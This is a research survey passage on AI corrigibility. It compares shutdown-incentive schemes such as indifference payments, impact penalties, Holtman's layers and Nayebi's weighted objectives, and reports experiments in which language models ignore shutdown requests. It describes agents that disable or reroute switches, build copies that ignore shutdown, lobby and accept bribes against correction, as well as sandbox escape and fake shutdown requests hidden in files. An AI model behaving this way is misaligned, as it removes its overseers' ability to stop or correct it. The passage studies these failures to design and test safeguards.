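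In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) tries to get useful work from such an agent by making shutdown difficult. The AI's main goal is to press its own off button, and its secondary goal is to help people. It works inside two nested sandboxes, barriers that limit what it can reach, and the button is just outside the inner one. Conitzer would make the outer barrier as strong as possible and the inner one just weak enough for a dangerously capable AI to get through. For example, visiting a particular website once could open the inner barrier, so an AI that gained free access to the internet would turn itself off. Solving puzzles about other people's beliefs could also open it, so an AI that was becoming good at manipulation could shut itself down too.

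Conitzer sets out four assumptions under which this would keep developers from ever building a dangerous AI:

- For every dangerous level of ability, a lower level is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers test an AI between those two levels before they build anything stronger.
- That AI escapes at once and presses the button.
- The developers then stop building stronger AIs.

If all four conditions hold, the warning always comes before the danger, but each could easily fail. Developers might overlook a dangerous ability, or a new model might skip the range in which the warning would come. The AI might also postpone pressing the button because earlier training taught it to finish every task.

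Soares and colleagues warned that an AI that wants to shut down may do harm to make people turn it off. It might also create other AIs to make sure it stays off. Conitzer would specify a quick, graceful shutdown through the button, but this again requires defining low impact, which is difficult.

The AI could also waste time on escape attempts. Suppose pressing the button is worth 100 points more than finishing the task. An attempt that uses half a point's worth of work is worthwhile only if it has more than a 0.5% chance of success, so an AI that soon sees its chances are lower will get on with the task. An AI that values shutdown above any amount of work may never stop trying.

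People could defeat the scheme too. After an AI shuts itself down, its developers may be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and turn the AI back on, especially if competitors are doing the same. If they do this each time, they will end up with an AI that is capable enough to be dangerous but can no longer reach the button. Conitzer also describes the opposite problem, in which the AI works well for years, people come to depend on it, and it then finds a way to turn itself off.

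## Combining several corrigibility interventions

Existing methods for keeping an AI correctable meet different requirements on Soares and colleagues' list, so a developer could combine several to cover the requirements that each one misses. Combining them could also cause new failures, because most of the methods change the same score.

### Utility indifference and the broken switch

Utility indifference gives the agent, on shutdown, the reward it would otherwise have expected to receive. In the switch example, this is 10 points, which removes the gain from disabling the switch.

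Now suppose the switch is already broken, so nobody can shut the agent down, and repairing it would take half a point off the agent's score. Without the payment, leaving the switch broken is worth 10 and repairing it is worth 7 − 0.5 = 6.5. With the payment, repairing it is worth 9.5. The payment reduces the advantage of leaving the switch broken from 3.5 points to 0.5, but the agent still scores more by leaving it broken. It would also build a copy that ignores shutdown if building one that obeys lowered its score slightly more.

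*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes another weakness, using small games in which an agent tries to learn what a person wants. A safe action gives the person 1 point, and a risky one gives either 2 points or −50, with equal probability. In one game out of ten, a programming error makes the agent see the loss as a gain, so it always takes the risky action. This loses the person an average of 2.5 points per game, more than they can win in the other games.

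A shutdown order doesn't help if the faulty agent can decide whether to obey it. If the programmers make obedience automatic, the person can ask for the safe action, shut the agent down if it heads for the risky one, and average 0.9 points. But the agent may find a route where shutdown orders can't reach it. A simple version of the payment keeps the agent off that route if the detour leaves it at all worse off, but fails if the detour benefits it even slightly, for instance because it can use the switch's parts for something else.

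The payment fails in the same way if the agent can finish faster by rerouting the cable that powers the switch. Rerouting is worth 10.5 points, more than the 10 for leaving the switch alone. Holtman found the same threshold in simulations of the car factory. The agent pressed or disabled the button when doing so would raise output by 1%, but not when it would reduce output by 1%.

Holtman's remedy is to make interference difficult. For example, a remote centre could keep sending signed messages that permit the agent to continue, and the agent would treat silence as an order to stop. To prevent shutdown, the agent would have to crack or steal the signing key.

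### Planning for shutdown without influencing it

Causal indifference is meant to give the agent a reason to prepare for shutdown. As Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, explain, the agent plans for a world in which someone orders it to shut down and a world in which nobody does. It maximises

task reward if nobody gives the order + shutdown reward if somebody does.

The agent's actions can't change how much each world counts, so it gains nothing by influencing the order. But it has to do well in both worlds. Suppose the shutdown reward is −k if the agent keeps running after the order and 0 if it stops. Leaving the switch broken is worth 10 − k and repairing it is worth 9.5, so the agent repairs it whenever k is above 0.5. For the same reason, it won't reroute the cable or build copies that ignore shutdown.

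The improvement doesn't extend to keeping people informed. A warning to the operator matters only because it may lead to a shutdown order, and the agent ignores that effect. So it has no reason to lie about a fault, but it also has no reason to spend effort reporting one.

Carey and Everitt prove that causal indifference works only under certain assumptions: the agent can obey, the person orders shutdown whenever continuing looks worse, and shutdown does no harm on average. The last assumption rules out an agent that makes itself indispensable, perhaps by taking over a power grid. They need a stronger assumption for utility indifference: the agent will still be able to obey no matter what it has done in pursuit of its task.

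They also propose an algorithm that imposes these conditions directly. It requires the person's true values as an input, and they acknowledge that a designer who knew those values could simply build an agent to pursue them.

### What each method covers

Interruptibility deals with incentives that an agent learns from experience. If an operator keeps stopping a robot at one doorway, the robot may learn that the doorway leads to low rewards and start avoiding it. Orseau and Armstrong showed how to make some learning algorithms safely interruptible, so that repeated interruptions don't distort what the agent learns. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the guarantee applies only to particular algorithms and only in the limit of endless learning.

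| Requirement | Utility indifference | Causal indifference | Interruptibility | Impact penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuts down when told | Yes, if it can still obey | Yes, if obeying is possible | Assumes people can override the agent | No |
| No incentive to prevent the order | Yes, unless interference pays in another way | Yes, unless influencing people pays in another way | In the limit, for some algorithms | Partly |
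| No incentive to cause the order | Same | Same | Same | Partly |
| Copies and successors obey too | No | Yes, if "shutdown" includes them | No | Partly |
| Otherwise does its task | Yes | Yes, apart from the cost of preparing | In the limit | Partly, since a strong penalty can stop all work |

The evidence behind these entries varies. Carey and Everitt cite proofs that indifference removes the incentive to control the order. They also cite counterexamples from Soares and colleagues that involve copies. The interruptibility column is based on later summaries of Orseau and Armstrong's work.

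The impact-penalty column applies the attainable utility preservation formula to the switch example. Provoking shutdown would reduce the auxiliary values of 7, 7 and 14 to zero, which gives the agent a penalty of 5 points when λ is 5. But the penalty gives the agent no reason to obey an order, and an agent can avoid the penalty by building a helper.

### Holtman's layers

Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, borrows a principle from the engineering of physical systems, which is to combine safety layers that fail in different ways. The first layer is a form of utility indifference. When people change the agent's goal, it receives

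value of continuing under the old goal − value of continuing under the new goal.

The agent calculates the compensating reward itself when the change happens, so designers don't have to guess the right amount in advance. In the car factory, this reward stopped the agent from lobbying at every lobbying strength Holtman tried.

But until its goal changes, the agent acts as if the goal will never change. It paused production to build extra equipment for petrol cars just before the public ended petrol car production, so the equipment was never used. It also did not give up one car to protect the equipment for making electric cars. That equipment later broke, and the agent produced nothing from then on.

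Holtman's second layer subtracts 10,000 points whenever an agent with the new goal could not reach a minimum score. With this penalty, the agent resumed the maintenance. It did not resume lobbying, because the penalty doesn't depend on when people press the button. It also stopped building a second assembly line that nobody could switch off.

The second layer would not cover a line that made only engines, because the new goal counts finished cars. Holtman expects capable agents to have an incentive to control such subagents anyway, so the claim that the design meets all five requirements depends partly on this expectation. Giving the agent only 90% of the first layer's compensation also stopped it from building the line, but it then lobbied a little.

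A third layer, a penalty for altering the agent's reward function, protects the first two. In one simulation without this penalty, the agent gave up its corrigibility for a bribe of six petrol cars. With a 10,000-point penalty, it took a bribe of 5,006 cars. Holtman warns that too large a penalty has side effects. The agent might spend heavily on protection against meteorites, or pay a small ransom to anyone who threatened to alter its goal.

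The first layer also failed in a slightly different world, where people would sabotage the factory if the agent kept making petrol cars after the change. The payment depends on what would have happened if the agent had ignored its new goal, so the prospect of sabotage lowered the payment and gave the agent a reason to delay the change. The agent lobbied only when its influence was moderate, so a test at one level of influence could miss the problem.

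### Combining three fixes in the switch example

Holtman's first two layers are the only pair here supported by both proofs and simulations. For other combinations, the switch example can at least show what might go wrong. It uses three fixes: a 10-point reward for shutdown, a 1-point upkeep penalty whenever the switch doesn't work, and an impact penalty with λ = 5. The table gives the agent's score when the switch works and when it is broken.

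| Fixes | Works: leave it alone | Works: reroute its cable | Broken: leave it | Broken: repair it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 10.5 | 10 | 6.5 |
| Payment | 10 | 10.5 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Upkeep penalty | 7 | 9.5 | 9 | 6.5 |
| Impact penalty | 7 | 8.4 | 10 | 5 |
| Payment and upkeep | 10 | 9.5 | 9 | 9.5 |
| Payment and impact | 10 | 8.4 | 10 | 8 |
| Upkeep and impact | 7 | 7.4 | 9 | 5 |
| All three | 10 | 7.4 | 9 | 8 |

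With only one of the fixes, the agent fails both tests because it still reroutes the cable and doesn't repair a broken switch. With the payment and the upkeep penalty together, it passes both. Adding the impact penalty makes the agent stop repairing the switch, because a working switch reduces what the agent can expect to achieve, and the penalty therefore deducts 1.5 points for the repair. To prevent this, the designer could drop the impact penalty or raise the upkeep penalty above 2 points.

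Other pairs of interventions are redundant. If a causally indifferent agent gives shutdown a fixed weight of 30%, the 10-point bonus for shutdown adds 3 points to every option and so changes none of the agent's choices.

The order in which interventions are added can matter too. Suppose the designer sets the payment at 10 and then makes the agent ask for approval at each step, which slows its work and cuts the value of the finished task to 8. Leaving the switch alone is now worth 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 10 = 8.6, which is less than the 9 from provoking shutdown. If the designer adds the approvals first and then calculates the payment, the payment is 8, so leaving the switch alone is worth 8 and provoking shutdown is worth 7.

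### Five objectives ranked by weight

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) designs the combination as a whole. In each round, the agent can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a human to approve it. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five scores. The weights below are illustrative.

| Objective | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 otherwise | α₁ = 10 |
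| Switch access | Minus any change in the chance that the switch works | α₂ = 7 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise | α₃ = 6 |
| Low impact | Minus the average change in auxiliary goals, from 0 to −1 | α₄ = 5 |
| Task | From −B to B | α₅ = 1 |

The weights must decrease down the list and meet three conditions:

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₄ > (2B ÷ |c_min|) × α₅

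Here c_min is the score for the mildest nonzero impact the agent can have. With B = 1 and c_min = −0.5, the conditions become 10 > 9.5, 6 > 3.5 and 5 > 4, so these weights satisfy all three.

The conditions ensure that lower objectives can never outweigh a higher one. An agent that waits instead of acting gains 20 points for deference. At worst it loses 12 points for truthfulness, 5 for impact and 2 for the task, for a net gain of 1 point. Replacing a lie with the truth yields a net gain of at least 5 points, and avoiding an unnecessary impact yields at least 0.5.

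These margins also determine how much error the design can tolerate:

chance of failure ≤ (1/1 + 1/5 + 1/0.5) × total error = 3.2 × total error

Total error is the planner's error plus four times the error in the learned score. If both errors are 0.01, the total is 0.05, and the agent acts without approval, lies, or causes an avoidable impact at most 16% of the time.

The fixed range for the task's value, if set correctly, answers one of Harms's objections, that a valuable enough task can outweigh any bonus for leaving people in control. But if the task could be worth 2 points instead of 1, the first condition would become 10 > 10.5 and fail.

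Mild impacts are a problem too. If the mildest one scored −0.01, low impact would need a weight above 200 and deference a weight above 300.

None of the three conditions includes the weight for switch access. In the single-round proof, an agent that waits can't disable the switch, so deference already preserves access to it. Real agents may be able to damage a switch while they wait for approval, which is a good reason to keep the switch-access objective and to test what happens without it.

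### What the guarantee assumes

Nayebi's abstract describes the learned scores as accurate on average, but the proof requires a limit on the error in every possible history. This is much harder to achieve, because a learned score can be accurate on nearly all its test cases and still be badly wrong in a rare case that an agent searching for high scores may find.

The guarantee also requires very accurate scores. If each of the five scores is wrong by 0.01 in the same direction, the weighted error is 0.01 × (10 + 7 + 6 + 5 + 1) = 0.29. Even with perfect planning, the limit on failure is then 3.2 × 4 × 0.29, or about 3.7, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. The limit is useful only if every score is accurate to within about 0.0027. Multiplying all the weights by ten wouldn't help, because the weighted error would grow as much as the margins.

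The proof holds even if errors in the five scores aren't independent, because it adds up the chances of each kind of failure. But shared mistakes make the total error larger. If the errors of 0.01 were random and independent, they would partly cancel, and a typical total would be about 0.15 instead of 0.29.

Nayebi suggests different signals for different objectives, such as the probability that a language model chooses to stop, its accuracy on factual questions, and changes in its internal activity. This variety should help, but if all the signals come from one model, a situation it misinterprets could distort several of them at once.

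An agent that constantly defers to people needs approval for every step. If it takes 200 steps an hour, it needs 200 approvals an hour, and the people giving them may stop reading the requests. In one of Nayebi's examples, the agent is perfectly corrigible but does harm every time, because the human approves everything. The agent also loses points for switching itself off without asking, even if it has found a dangerous fault. Carey had considered a similar idea, having an agent defer to people whenever it was indifferent to shutdown, but objected that this would defeat the purpose of giving the agent autonomy.

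When there are several rounds, the proof also requires the agent to care very little about the future. With the weights above, its discount factor must be below about 0.0085, meaning that a point one round later is worth less than about 0.85% of a point now.

No weights work with a discount factor above one ninth, because the first three weights must each exceed the fourth, although the appendix suggests that other weights would allow a factor of up to a third. Holtman's factory agent had a discount factor of 0.9. Nayebi proposes limiting the size of rewards when the factor is higher, but the limits would also have to preserve the margins between the objectives.

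Finally, the proof assumes that every copy or subagent inherits the five objectives unchanged. Nayebi shows that no method can decide for every altered agent whether it will ever break the rules, although people can check an agent's behaviour over a limited number of steps.

### Subtracting unwanted traits from a model

Another proposal would combine fixes inside a model's parameters. Developers would list traits that together make an AI hard to correct, such as seeking power, being persuasive and understanding its own situation. For each trait, they would train a copy of the model to have more of it and record how the parameters changed. They would then subtract all these changes from the original model:

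new parameters = original parameters − (change for trait 1 + change for trait 2 + ...)

Researchers have used this kind of subtraction to make a model produce less toxic text with little loss of ability. Training a model to show a trait may also be easier than training it never to show one.

The proposal assumes that the effects add up, which nobody has shown for these traits. Seeking power and persuading people may both depend on predicting how people will react. If training for each trait strengthens that ability, subtracting both changes removes it twice, which could make the model worse at useful tasks. Training a copy to seek power may also change unrelated behaviour, as training on insecure code did, and the subtraction would include those changes.

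One of the listed traits, an agent's understanding of its own situation, is also useful. Without it, the agent may not realise that it has a switch worth repairing or copies that need to stop. Later training could also bring back removed traits, just as it undoes some edits to a model's factual knowledge. Developers would therefore have to measure the effects of removing each trait alone and all of them together.

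### How current models respond to shutdown

Formal guarantees don't show how current language models behave. In Schlatter and colleagues' experiment with maths problems, three models usually avoided shutdown, but did so much less often when given clearer instructions. Thorstad reports that Grok 4 still avoided shutdown in 67% of runs after the researchers told it that it should shut down even if this interrupted its task.

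In their follow-up, researchers at Google DeepMind found that resistance also disappeared when they told models that a more capable system would replace them. This is hard to explain if the models had been resisting in order to survive. But the researchers' write-up, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, warns that resistance could return in a modified environment or over many more runs.

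Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues tested a wider range of situations in *ShutdownMod* (2026). They inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work and observed what each model did next. The model could check a digital signature to see whether a request came from its operator. Across 63,000 tests, the seven models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4% in recordings of real developers' work.

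Some models continued even after confirming the signature, often to finish the task. When a request included the explanation that the computing budget was almost used up, Kimi K3 treated this as a reason to hurry.

Biyani and colleagues also ran tests without signatures and hid fake shutdown requests in files that the models read. The table gives the results for the command-line tasks.

| Model | Ignored real requests, with signatures | Ignored real requests, without signatures | Stopped for fake requests |
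|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without signatures, obeying shutdown requests tends to conflict with ignoring instructions hidden in files. Qwen and Fable 5 rarely stopped for fake requests but often ignored real ones, while Gemini did the reverse. Signatures seem to ease the conflict, since they let a model obey real requests without trusting every piece of text. However, the table's figures for fake requests come from runs without signatures, so they don't show how well a model that can check signatures would both obey real requests and ignore fake ones.

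These tests cover only the first of the five requirements. As Biyani and colleagues point out, an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for shutdown would get a perfect score.

### A test plan for combined interventions

In the switch example, separate tests would have led a developer to reject the payment and the upkeep penalty, which worked together, while a test of all three fixes would not have shown which one to remove. A practical plan has five steps:

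1. Test the original system, each intervention alone and a stronger version of each.
2. Test every pair, to find overlaps and conflicts.
3. Test both orders where order can matter. This includes any two rounds of training, and any payment or penalty whose size depends on another fix.
4. Test the full set that the developer intends to release.
5. Remove one intervention at a time from the full set. If nothing gets worse, that intervention may be unnecessary, and if something improves, it was causing harm.

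Five interventions need 22 configurations, not counting the stronger versions and alternative orders, compared with 32 for every combination. Ten interventions need 67 instead of 1,024. The plan can miss a conflict that appears only among three or four interventions and disappears in the full set, but the developer isn't planning to release those smaller sets.

Each configuration needs separate measurements for the five requirements, since a total score can hide a failure:

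- **Obeying:** Does the agent stop for real requests and ignore fake ones?
- **Preventing:** If the switch or the operator is within its reach, does it interfere?
- **Provoking:** Does it misbehave, or invent a fault, to get itself shut down?
- **Copies and upkeep:** Do its subagents stop too, and does it repair or report a broken switch?
- **Ordinary work:** How much slower or less useful does it become?

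Developers should run these tests at several levels of ability, because Holtman's agent lobbied only when its influence was moderate. They should also keep some tests out of training and repeat the plan when the model changes.

When estimating a failure rate, the number of independent situations matters more than the number of runs. Fable 5 complied in all 3,000 of its signed command-line tests, but these came from only 50 tasks, each used 60 times. If all 3,000 tests were independent, the true failure rate would probably be below 0.1%. If a model always behaved the same way within a task, the results would amount to 50 successes, which would rule out only failure rates above about 6%.
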